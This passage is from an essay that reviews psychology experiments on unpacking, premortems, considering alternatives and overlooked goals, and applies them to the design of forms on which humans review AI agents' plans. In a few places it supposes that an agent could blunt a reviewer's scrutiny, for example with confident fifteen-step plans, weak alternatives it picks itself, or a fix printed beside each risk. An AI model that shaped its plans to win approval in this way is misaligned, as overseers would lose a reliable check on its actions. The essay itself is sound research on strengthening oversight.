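The students may also have taken the list as a hint, since someone who mentions bleeding around the brain presumably thinks it possible. Redelmeier and colleagues argue that hints can't fully explain their results, because the physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. That argument applies to the heart patient but not to the scan. A reviewer could likewise reasonably assume that somebody put "lost email refusals" on an approval form because it had happened before. The hint is useful if that is true, but misleading if the designer copied the list from another product.

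### Search planners

In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) tested people whose job includes estimating the probability of a residual. When someone goes missing in the wilderness, planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments and give each a probability. They also give one to the residual, the "rest of the world" outside the search area. According to Hill, the most common reason for not finding a lost person in reasonable time is that the person had left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it.

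Hill recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference who had planned about 26 searches on average. He showed them a map and told them about a missing deer hunter. On average, they gave an 80% probability that the hunter was in the search area and 17% that he was in the rest of the world. Half of them then judged five segments inside the area one by one, while the other half judged five ways the hunter could have left it. Everyone then gave the two overall probabilities again.

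The planners raised the probability for the rest of the world by about 4 percentage points after considering the ways out, and lowered it by nearly 3 after considering the segments. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their probability for the possibility they had unpacked. Some may have felt bound to the answer they had already given. Experience didn't seem to protect them from the effect. Of the 16 most experienced planners, 8 showed it, compared with 3 of the 16 least experienced, though this difference could be chance.

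A few points can matter in a search. If a search of the whole area finds nobody, planners should update the probability that the hunter is outside it from r to

r / (1 − d(1 − r))

where d is the probability that the search would have found him if he had been inside. Hill's two groups ended at averages of 14% and 22%, having started 3 points apart. Suppose d is 0.5. A planner who begins at 14% should move to 25% after one failed search, 39% after two and 57% after three. A planner who begins at 22% should move to 36% and then 53%, and so will think it more likely than not that the hunter has left the area one search earlier.

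That is good if the hunter has left and bad if he hasn't. Hill told the planners that the case was fictional and had no right answer, so the experiment can't show which group was more accurate. He also warns against overcorrecting, since the first searchers to pass a lost person often miss them. He suggests having half of a planning team consider the segments while the other half considers the ways out. A company with two reviewers for each plan could similarly ask one how the plan might work and the other how it might fail.

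Hill's figures also show a much larger effect than the change in the overall estimates. The planners who judged the five ways out separately gave them probabilities that totalled 72% on average, but when they then judged the rest of the world as a whole, they said 22%. Adding up the separate answers would therefore produce a very different search plan from using the final answer. The designer of an approval form also has to choose between these two methods, and that choice may matter more than which failures the form lists.

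### Lists that make an event seem less likely

Before Sloman and colleagues found that naming a few diseases can make death from disease seem less likely, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) had found a similar effect in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*. They questioned 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. In one question, students read about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, while others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

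Across seven such questions, the average answer was 56% with no example and 57% with a typical example such as tarantulas, but fell to 45% with an atypical example such as horses.

Two more groups studied a list of words for a minute, supposedly for a memory test, before answering the question with no example in it. One group's list included words like "tarantulas" and the other's included words like "horses". Both groups averaged 55%. Having horses in mind made a difference only when the question mentioned them. If overseers behave the same way, far-fetched failures would do little harm in a training manual but could make reviewers less careful if they appeared in the question. Listing likely failures in the manual might not help much either.

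This evidence is weaker than the fault-tree evidence, partly because there is no correct answer about Sarah. The pattern was clear when the researchers compared students but only marginal when they compared questions, so it may depend partly on which seven questions they used.

Typical examples had no effect here, although naming the branches of a fault tree had a large one. One likely reason is that the students with the fault tree gave every branch its own number, whereas Sarah's judges gave a single number for the whole description. Under support theory, separate judgments should add up to more than a single judgment of the list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues note that even Rottenstreich and Tversky, who are proponents of the theory, predicted an increase in a single judgment in three cases and observed it in only two. A designer who wants reviewers to take a failure seriously should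 therefore probably ask about it separately, but not add up the answers.

The way possibilities are presented can lower a probability judgment, as can an example's content. Redden and Frederick found in 2011 that people judged rolling "a 2, 4 or 6" on a die to be less likely than rolling an even number. They attributed this to the longer description being harder to process. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely after learning the small probabilities of the separate pathways to it. A safety report that gave a plan a 1% chance of losing records and a 0.5% chance of leaking them might therefore reassure a reviewer more than it should.

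The variety of the examples matters too, though less. In the experiments that included the lists of European cities, varied examples raised the average judgment by about 5 or 6 percentage points. Hadjichristidis and colleagues checked whether people who read the similar examples had understood the category more narrowly. Some had on three of the twelve questions, but the effect was about as large on the other nine. In a later experiment with 494 people, those who had read varied examples could name members of slightly more subcategories (2.99 against 2.76), but this didn't account for their higher judgments.

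In one of these experiments, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 297 people to imagine someone who held tickets 51 to 100 in a lottery of 100 tickets, and so had a one-half chance of winning. Some judged how likely this person was to win with "#70, #72, #74 or any other of their lottery tickets", and others read 57, 74 and 89 instead. On a scale from 1 (not at all probable) to 6 (very probable), the average was 3.68 for the similar numbers and 3.98 for the varied ones. If the middle of the scale, 3.5, stands for an even chance, the varied list made people less accurate. But people may not use the scale that way, so the safer conclusion is only that a varied list raises judgments even when the list gives no reason for a higher judgment.

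### How long a task will take

Experiments on time estimates have an advantage over most experiments on probability, because researchers can check the estimates against how long the task actually takes. People usually finish later than they predict, even when they know that similar tasks took longer than expected. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher suggests one possible reason is that people have an incomplete idea of the steps involved. If so, listing the steps should make their predictions more accurate.

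Kruger and Evans tested this in 2004. In one experiment, which Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas describe in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, people predicted how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they were buying for predicted more days. In another, people who first listed the steps in formatting a document also predicted that it would take longer.

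These longer estimates were also more accurate on average. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues report in *Bigger Not Better* that listing consistently reduced the underestimation in Kruger and Evans's experiments. But the lists usually did not improve discrimination, which for time estimates means predicting more time for the people who will take longer. Because all of the predictions had been too short to begin with, anything that lengthened them would have brought the average closer to the truth, whether or not people had learned anything from their lists.

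Other researchers have had less success. *Backward planning*, a paper on a different remedy for the planning fallacy, describes the results as mixed. It cites a similar "segmentation effect", in which people allot more total time when they schedule the parts of a task separately. But it also cites two 1997 studies, by Byram and by Connolly and Dean, in which breaking a task down did not help. Lists also seem to help less when the task has few parts, which would make sense if they work by reminding people of steps they would otherwise forget.

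Huang (2021) reports another failure in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*. Two surveys of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, provided no evidence that unpacking a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy. This is weak evidence against Kruger and Evans. A nonsignificant result can't by itself show that there is no effect, and a to-do list already divides work into parts, so unpacking it further may have added little.

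Time estimates also depend on which parts of a task people think about. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how many minutes they would need to format a dictionary entry. The average was 8.5 minutes when the question mentioned no particular steps, 6.2 when it mentioned adding italics and boldface "among other things", and 12.7 when it mentioned inserting phonetic characters, which people find slower. The decrease from 8.5 to 6.2 was statistically significant, but the increase from 8.5 to 12.7 was not.

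The position of a step within the task also mattered. Another 101 students imagined that they had just been jogging and had a date that evening. With men's and women's answers weighted equally, they estimated that they would need 58 minutes to get ready, but 74 if the question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes and 49 if it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen. Neither step takes long. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people use the step as a reference point and imagine what comes after it in more detail than what comes before. In a follow-up with 67 people, those who read about the jogging clothes said they had pictured the preparations more fully.

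If this holds for AI plans, a question about the last step of the database clean-up ("…and send the final report") might lead reviewers to give little thought to the merge and the deletions. A question that begins with the first step would be safer.

In a further experiment, 125 students read the plain question, one that mentioned showering, or one that mentioned getting dressed. People think of both steps without help. The average estimates were 49 minutes for the plain question, 58 with dressing and 65 with showering. These differences were not statistically significant, and Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that typical steps have no effect, but a modest increase remains quite possible.

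None of these students formatted the entry or went on the date, so the experiments show only which way the estimates moved. The students also read steps the researchers had chosen, whereas Kruger and Evans had people write their own lists. People who write their own may be less likely to focus on an odd step, but Hadjichristidis and colleagues leave that question to future research.

Carney and Ülkümen's 2023 conference poster, *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, proposes that the effect of listing more steps on time estimates depends on why people are unsure. Each extra step is another thing that could go wrong if people think the outcome is a matter of chance, but extra steps may feel like better instructions if they think it is a matter of knowledge. In the experiment, 1,150 people read an article that presented cooking as either a game of chance or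 a game of skill, then estimated the cooking time for a recipe. The recipe had either 5 steps or the same information split into 15. The 15-step version led to higher estimates only among people who had read that cooking was a game of chance.

The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and nobody cooked the recipe. Still, the idea suggests a risk for AI oversight. An agent that presents its plan in fifteen confident steps may seem competent, and the reviewer might then find the detail reassuring instead of considering how each step could fail.

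### Predictions checked against spending

In the clearest test of whether lists improve accuracy, Peetz and colleagues asked students to predict their spending and later asked what they had spent. Some students listed their expected expenses before predicting and the others did so afterwards, so that any effect of the list on spending itself would be the same for everyone. The researchers expected people to underestimate their spending over a week but to predict it fairly well for a weekend, a holiday or a particular event, so they could also see what a list does when there is little error to correct.

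The amounts in the table are averages, and the correlations show how well the predictions distinguished students who later spent a lot from those who spent little.

| What students predicted | No list first: predicted / spent | List first: predicted / spent | Correlation, no list first | Correlation, list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week | 83 / 131 | 170 / 173 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Next weekend | 60 / 73 | 117 / 79 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
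| A holiday | 416 / 489 | 624 / 517 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Next week (second study) | 112 / 150 | 179 / 180 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| A single event | 48 / 51 | 105 / 80 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

The lists raised every prediction, by between about a half and slightly more than double. This removed the underestimate for a week's spending but produced overestimates for the weekend, the holiday and the single event, where students had been nearly right or slightly too low.

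The list helped students predict a week's spending, but the near-perfect match in the table overstates how much, because part of it is luck. In the first study, the students who made their lists first happened to spend more than the others. Had they spent 131, as the others did, their prediction of 170 would have been about 30% too high. Their prediction was still much closer to the average spending of both groups, about 150, than the other group's prediction of 83.

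The lists did not reliably improve discrimination. The correlation fell in three of the five comparisons and rose in two. Some of these changes are large, but the groups were small (21 to 40 students each in the first three rows), and many students dropped out before reporting their spending. The safest reading is that the lists made predictions bigger without making students better at telling an expensive week from a cheap one.

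The lists help to explain this. In the first study, students bought about half of the things they had listed, and about half of what they bought wasn't on the list. Students who wrote the list before predicting were no better at foreseeing their purchases than those who wrote it afterwards. They also didn't become less confident in their predictions, even when the list had made those predictions worse.

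For the database reviewer, the equivalent would be a list of possible failures that made every plan look riskier, whether sound or flawed. Like the students, the reviewer could not tell from their own impression whether the list had helped. The company could find out by having reviewers judge old plans whose results it knows, with and without the list.

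## Experiments that ask people to imagine other outcomes or a failed plan

A designer can only list failures that somebody has already thought of, so uncovering others requires questions that prompt reviewers to think of them. Psychologists have tested several that might do this. One of the oldest, consider-the-opposite, asks people for reasons their first judgment might be wrong.

### Considering the opposite

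Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared asking people to imagine other outcomes with asking them to be fair. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People in this position tend to find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of their original view. The researchers told some participants to be as objective as a judge or juror, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

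The second instruction corrected the bias better than the first. Lord and colleagues found the same in another experiment, in which people tested an impression of someone's personality. Their experiments had 150 participants in total. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing to do differently. "Please review this plan carefully" may fail for the same reason. When an agent blames a faulty import for the duplicates in a database, a more useful question might be "Would you find this evidence convincing if it pointed to a different cause?"

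Participants who judged both studies by the same standard could still have been too strict or too lenient with both, though.

The method also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. The estimates of experts who listed arguments against the number shifted less. An agent's forecast that a clean-up will take three hours could anchor a reviewer in the same way, so a form could ask the reviewer why three hours might be wrong.

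### Explaining one alternative

Many judgments have no single opposite. For example, if the import didn't cause the duplicates, many other things could have. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested whether explaining any other possibility is enough to reduce bias.

The studies started from explanation bias, in which people who explain how something might happen then think it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. In the first study, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the answers showed no link between risk-taking and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters then estimated the correlation at 0.65 on average, and those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated −0.17. Other students explained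 two different relationships in turn. Whichever two they explained, their average estimate was between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 from students who had explained nothing.

Hirt and Markman call these judgments "debiased", but that only means that they matched the judgments of students who had explained nothing. The answers on the page had a correlation of zero. Students may have had other reasons to think that firefighters need to take risks, so a judgment of 0.3 isn't necessarily wrong. Still, the second explanation only removed the bias that the first had introduced. An overseer will probably gain most from such a prompt when something has already made one answer too attractive. An agent's own justification of its plan might do that, although reading a justification could have a weaker effect than writing one, as these students did.

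In the second study, 548 students read about two fictional school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Students who explained a convincing win by one team then favored that team. The bias disappeared if they then explained a win by the other team, or even a narrow win by the same team. But their memories stayed one-sided. Among students who had explained two Medway wins, 69% of the relevant facts they recalled favored Medway, compared with 62% among students who had explained nothing. So the second task didn't work by giving people a balanced set of facts.

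Hirt and Markman think it works by leading people to imagine further outcomes on their own. But the instructions for the second task also reminded students that the result of the game was still open, and that reminder alone might have produced some of the effect.

The third study showed that a second explanation doesn't always help. Early in the 1993 season, 115 baseball fans estimated the probability that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division.

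| What the fans explained first | Average probability for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Florida Marlins were in their first season, and hardly anyone expected them to do well. Explaining how they might win made no clear difference to the estimate for the Expos, but explaining each of the more plausible alternatives removed the bias.

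Even the lower estimates were probably too high. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, although on average they ranked the Phillies slightly ahead. If the Phillies' chance was higher than 46%, less than 8% was left for the other six teams. The physicians in Tel Aviv made a similar error when they judged a heart patient's possible outcomes one at a time.

*Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives* (Hirt, Kardes and Markman, 2004) describes a similar experiment on professional basketball, with 228 students. Some students explained why the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division, then why a strong rival, the Los Angeles Lakers, might win it. Their estimates of Portland's chances fell to about the level of students who had explained nothing. Others also explained a Portland win first, but then explained a win by the Los Angeles Clippers,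 a consistently bad team. They gave Portland a better chance than students who had explained only the Portland win.

A weak alternative can make the first option look stronger. A reviewer who has to name another way to clean up a database, and can only think of checking a million records by hand, may approve the agent's plan more readily than before. The same could happen if the agent chooses the alternatives shown on the form and they are all poor.

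The effect of the question also depended on the person. Hirt and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure need for structure, a preference for order, predictability and clear answers. Students with a low need for structure responded strongly to the question about the Lakers. Their estimates for Portland fell below those of other low-need students who had explained nothing. Students with a high need for structure responded less. Reviewers who like clear answers may therefore benefit less from a prompt to imagine other outcomes.

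Hirt and colleagues also tested whether the habit of considering alternatives carries over to other tasks. After explaining a Portland win, some students named either two or eight rivals to the favorite in an unrelated contest (the football championship or best television comedy). Among students with a low need for structure, those who had named two rivals then gave Portland a lower chance of winning than those who had named eight. The number of rivals made no clear difference among the other students.

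Hirt and colleagues conclude that an easy exercise in one area can make some people more open to alternatives in another. But this rests on comparing people who named two alternatives with people who named eight, not with people who named none. The difference could be because naming two made people more open or because naming eight made them less so. This is weak evidence for giving overseers a warm-up exercise before a day of reviews.

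### When alternatives are hard to find

Most research on the harm from asking for too many alternatives comes from experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think they would have predicted it. Overseers may show this bias when they investigate an agent's mistake, and they may also make the related error of judging a decision by its outcome. The usual advice is to think of ways events could have gone differently. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker predicted that this would make the bias worse if people found it hard to think of alternatives.

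Students read a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some didn't learn who won. Others read that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had, and some of these students listed 2 or 10 ways the other side could have won. The table shows how likely students thought the winner's victory would have seemed if the result were unknown. In the first experiment, students judged the loser's chances instead, so the table shows 100% minus their estimates.

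| | First experiment (56 students) | Second experiment (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know who won | 45% | 48% |
| Knew, listed nothing | not tested | 58% |
| Knew, listed 2 ways | 55% | 54% |
| Knew, listed 10 ways | 76% | 68% |

Sanna and colleagues explain the last row by how hard it is to list ten alternatives. Students asked for ten ways the Gurkhas could have won think of a few quickly and then struggle. (In the first experiment, they managed fewer than seven on average.) They take this difficulty as evidence that there were few such ways, since more would have come to mind if there had been many. They conclude that the British were bound to win and that anyone could have seen it coming. As a result, they find the alternatives less believable than students who listed only two do, even though they thought of more.

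The experiments offer weaker support for short lists. In the second experiment, students who listed two alternatives rated the known outcome 54% likely, compared with 58% for students who listed none. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Long lists might also do harm because people who run out of good ideas start writing down bad ones. One student, for example, suggested assassinating British commanders. Explaining a Clippers win made Portland look stronger, and a list that ends in far-fetched alternatives might similarly make the known outcome look more certain, whether or not people notice how hard the list was to write.

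Sanna and Schwarz tried to separate the effort of thinking of alternatives from their content in *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003). People listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, unless people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. In that case, there was only a trend toward less bias. This suggests that bad ideas alone didn't cause the increase, because it depended on how people explained the difficulty.

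*Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports the same backfire in people who contracted their brow muscles, as if concentrating hard, while they thought about alternatives. It also reports that listing many thoughts about the known outcome made it seem less likely.

The study whose task most resembles approving a plan asked people about a future outcome rather than a past one. In *Integrating Temporal Biases* (2004), Sanna and Schwarz asked 227 psychology students about an exam. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their chance of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale. Listing 3 things that might make them do badly lowered this to 6.9, and listing 12 things that might make them do well lowered it to 7.0.

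The students also predicted when they would finish studying and how long it would take, and the researchers averaged the two answers. Students who listed nothing averaged 4.4 days, whereas those who answered minutes before the exam averaged 0.3. Listing 3 reasons for failure lowered the prediction to 1.1 days, but listing 12 left it at 4.5. If reviewers behaved like this, asking them for 12 ways a plan could fail would leave them about as optimistic as asking for none.

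### Doubts about the backfire

Lawrence Sanna is the first author of all four of these papers, and there are serious doubts about his work. According to Retraction Watch's *Invalid data prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna* (2012), the psychologist Uri Simonsohn raised concerns about Sanna's data in 2011. The University of North Carolina, where Sanna had done the research, formed a committee to investigate but never published its findings. Sanna resigned from his next post, at the University of Michigan, in 2012. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) covers the retraction of a closely related paper, on how feelings of ease affect judgments of the past. According to the journal's notice, the data were invalid and Sanna was solely responsible.

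In May 2021, the psychologist Uli Schimmack examined Sanna's unretracted work, including the three hindsight papers, in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021). All nine effects he looked at were larger than one standard deviation, which is unusual in this field, and he found no credible replications. Schwarz, who co-wrote the hindsight papers, replied that he wasn't present when Sanna ran the experiments. But he saw no reason to expect a replication to fail, because the pattern fits many other studies.

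Those other studies are in dispute too. They go back to a 1991 experiment in which people who recalled 12 examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled 6. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 142 papers on such effects and found a medium-sized average effect. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successful experiments, might account for up to a third of it. They also found that the feeling of ease explained only about a third to a half of the effect, so something else, perhaps the quality of the examples, must contribute.

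Schimmack reanalysed their data in Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). When he gave larger studies more weight and corrected for publication bias, the average effect was close to zero. He also describes two failed attempts to replicate the 1991 experiment, one with 1,323 people.

The effect may be real for some kinds of judgment. In *The Role of Ease of Retrieval and Attribution in Memory Judgments*, people who had to recall 12 childhood events were more likely than those who recalled 4 to conclude that they had forgotten large parts of their childhood. Schimmack accepts that judgments about memory could be an exception. That would make sense, because struggling to remember something is good evidence about one's memory but poor evidence about a war in Nepal.

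Hirt and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't depend on Sanna's data, but their results are mixed. Students with a low need for structure gave the football and television favorites a lower chance after naming two rivals than after naming eight. Students with a high need for structure gave them a lower chance after naming eight, as if they had counted the rivals. The eighth-best rival is also weaker than the second-best, so even the first result may be due as much to the quality of the rivals as to the effort of finding them.

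Designers therefore have little solid evidence that a long list of alternatives will make overseers more confident. They still have a good reason not to demand ten, because a fixed number forces people to include implausible alternatives, and two experiments that Sanna did not work on suggest that these are useless or harmful. A form that asks for one or two realistic alternatives, with room for more, avoids the problem whichever explanation is right.

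### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article for managers. In his version, a team hears the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly, and each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. The team members then take turns reading out their reasons, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

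Klein cited one piece of research, published by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. In their experiments, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiments didn't measure this. If a premortem takes a reviewer from ten reasons to thirteen, the extra three could include the flaw that would have ruined the clean-up, or they could all be variations on one reason, such as a power cut.

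Later experiments have mostly measured confidence. Collins describes one from 2010 in which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

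The recovery in confidence was justified if the solutions were good. But people may also feel reassured just because they wrote an answer next to each problem. The group whose confidence fell furthest also had the most room to recover. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students' confidence was most accurate before the premortem, after it, or after they wrote solutions. An approval form that shows an agent's fix beside each risk may restore a reviewer's confidence in the same way, whether or not the fix works.

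These results don't fit well with Sanna's exam study, in which students who listed 12 reasons for failure were no less optimistic. A premortem also asks for as many reasons as possible, yet confidence fell. One difference is that Klein's procedure sets no number, so people can stop when they run out of ideas.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott measured students' confidence in a plan for responding to a security breach at a university. The plan gave people five days to change their email passwords. Among 53 students, those who imagined the plan had failed (a premortem) lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence changed about as much when people did the premortem alone as in groups.

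That result is mildly encouraging for overseers, who often work alone, but the experiment was small, and groups may benefit in ways that confidence ratings don't measure. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had hardly spoken pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that would solve this but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem made it acceptable for people to say what they already knew. A lone reviewer doesn't need that permission, so the premortem question can help only by bringing new problems to mind.

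The best evidence that premortems do this comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Experts who didn't know which method a team had used then scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and suggested better changes.

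The scenario came from a real project, so the experts could also check the lists against what had gone wrong. The premortem teams were better at finding serious problems that the original project had missed. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in confidence. But 101 people make only about 20 teams, and the teams were improving a plan, not deciding whether to approve it. An approver would also need to know how many of the other risks on the list were false alarms.

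There is also a little evidence on performance. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military way of checking plans. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and neither the planning nor the exercises took longer. But a premortem isn't clearly better than other questions about failure. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem and those who imagined a worst case produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, though of different kinds. In another comparison, with 82 people, the premortem did produce more reasons.

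People who become less confident in a plan don't necessarily act to improve it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem reduced people's confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. But it didn't make them more likely to try to improve their results, for instance by doing more research or revising a prediction.

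These people were explaining their own failures, which gave them a motive to blame luck. The reviewer of an agent's plan may not have that motive, but can still write "the server crashed", feel less sure about the clean-up, and approve it unchanged. A designer could ask for a cause that somebody can check before the agent starts, and then ask what the reviewer found. For the database, that might mean running the merge on a copy and checking whether any email refusals were lost.

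## Experiments on options and goals that people leave out

A reviewer who estimates every risk of a plan correctly can still choose badly by overlooking a better option or forgetting a goal the plan should serve. Researchers have studied both omissions, mostly in people making choices for themselves.

### Options that a choice rules out

Economists define the opportunity cost of a choice as the value of the best option it rules out. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues (2009) tested whether shoppers consider opportunity costs without being reminded of them. They asked 150 students to imagine finding a DVD they had wanted for a long time, on sale for $14.99. Some students chose between buying it and not buying it. For the others, the form described not buying as keeping the $14.99 "for other purchases". In the first group, 75% said they would buy the DVD, compared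 with 55% in the second.

The extra words gave the students no new information, since everybody knows that unspent money can still be spent. The effect also appeared with real money, though that result was only borderline significant. Frederick and colleagues paid 88 students $10 and had them buy either a $10 travel mug or a plain one for $3.99. The plain mug's share rose from 40% to 60% when its description mentioned the $6.01 left over.

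Thinking harder about the options did not have the same effect as the reminder. In another experiment, 235 students chose between a $700 stereo and a $1,000 one, and some of them first had to list every advantage and disadvantage of each. Of the students who made lists, 70% chose the cheaper stereo without the reminder, and 86% chose it when its description ended "leaving you $300 in cash". The figures were similar for students who made no lists (66% and 87%). Only 13% of those who made lists without the reminder mentioned anything else they could do with the money. So a form that asks for the pros and cons of an agent's plan may get a careful answer that doesn't mention any other plans.

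Some students came up with the alternatives themselves by first listing things they would like to buy for about $20, in what looked like a separate study. Of these students, 47% then chose the cheaper of two phones that differed by $20, compared with 30% of students who had listed nothing.

But the alternative has to be attractive. The $300 reminder had much less effect when Frederick and colleagues suggested spending the money on a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. These students had a poor alternative to consider, like the basketball fans who explained how a bad team might win.

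### How large the effect is

Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments from 12 papers, with 14,005 observations. On average, mentioning the opportunity cost changed the odds of a choice by a factor of 1.48, which psychologists consider a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.22). If 75% of people would buy a DVD without a reminder, a change of that size would leave 67% buying it, rather than 55%.

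Even this may be too high, because larger experiments found smaller effects and two statistical tests pointed to publication bias. The 2009 experiments were outliers. Without them, the tests no longer found bias, and the factor fell to 1.34 (d = 0.16), which would put the share buying the DVD at 69%, though the effect was still clearly above zero.

Maguire and colleagues also looked for conditions that make the effect stronger or weaker, without much success. The effect seemed larger for purchases of $500 to $1,000 than for those under $20, but all the experiments in the higher price range came from the 2009 paper. Choices between money now and money later showed a smaller effect than shopping, but this difference was no longer significant without the 2009 experiments. Participants' average age made no clear difference. More than half of the experiments were about shopping, and nearly all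 the choices were hypothetical, so the average is weaker evidence about other kinds of decision.

In the experiment closest to oversight, people decided on somebody else's behalf. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, put members of the Swedish public and international experts on health-care priorities in the role of policy makers. Participants were 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to invest in a health programme after a reminder that the money could fund other programmes. But an unpublished study by the same researchers on rationing particular treatments found no effect.

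Persson and Tinghög also found no overall effect of the reminder on private purchases. Younger participants bought less after the reminder, as the theory predicts, but older participants bought more. The researchers hadn't planned to compare age groups, so this difference could be due to chance. It is still a reason to test a reminder on the people who will see it, because an average effect near zero can hide opposite effects in two groups.

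### Goals that people forget

A reviewer who has several options still needs to know what the plan is for. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested how well people list their own goals. They asked business students to write down what mattered to them in choosing a business school, and then showed them a list of 28 possible goals. The students ticked every goal that applied to them and marked the ones they had already written down.

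The 62 students who completed the task ticked an average of 13.6 goals on the list, but had thought of only 6.0 of them before they saw it. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five goals they ranked highest. In a second study, 70 students on an executive course ranked their goals about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones had been their own idea. By that ranking, 35% had left out their most important goal.

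In a third study, students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their goals, with a reminder halfway through. Even with this extra time, the 28 who finished thought of fewer than half of the goals they later ticked. On a scale of importance from 1 to 9, they rated the goals they had thought of at 7.4 on average and those they had only recognised at 6.8.

Recognising a goal is much easier than thinking of it, and perhaps too easy, because few people will deny wanting an internship to be "enjoyable" once somebody asks. Bond and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a goal that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the list students rated. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't calling everything important. But this goal wasn't on the list they ticked, so its rating doesn't show how readily they would have ticked something irrelevant. The proportion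 of missing goals also depends on the list, because a longer one gives people more to recognise. The figure of about half is therefore a rough guide to how much a reviewer will forget.

The same thing happened at Seagate Software, a new firm built from about a dozen acquisitions. Keeney interviewed 12 executives there about what the company should achieve. Together they named 39 specific goals, but each executive named only 14 on average. As a group, they agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted, though they didn't confirm each goal individually. A single reviewer of a database plan is also unlikely to know all of a company's goals. Somebody in finance would probably mention the tax records, and somebody in marketing the email refusals.

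### Prompts that recover missing goals

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) went on to test ways of helping people remember their goals. In the largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 goals for an internship, then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important goals at first, and that most can add more with a little thought.

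| Second request | Goals added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.6 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.8 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.1 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.9 | 94% |
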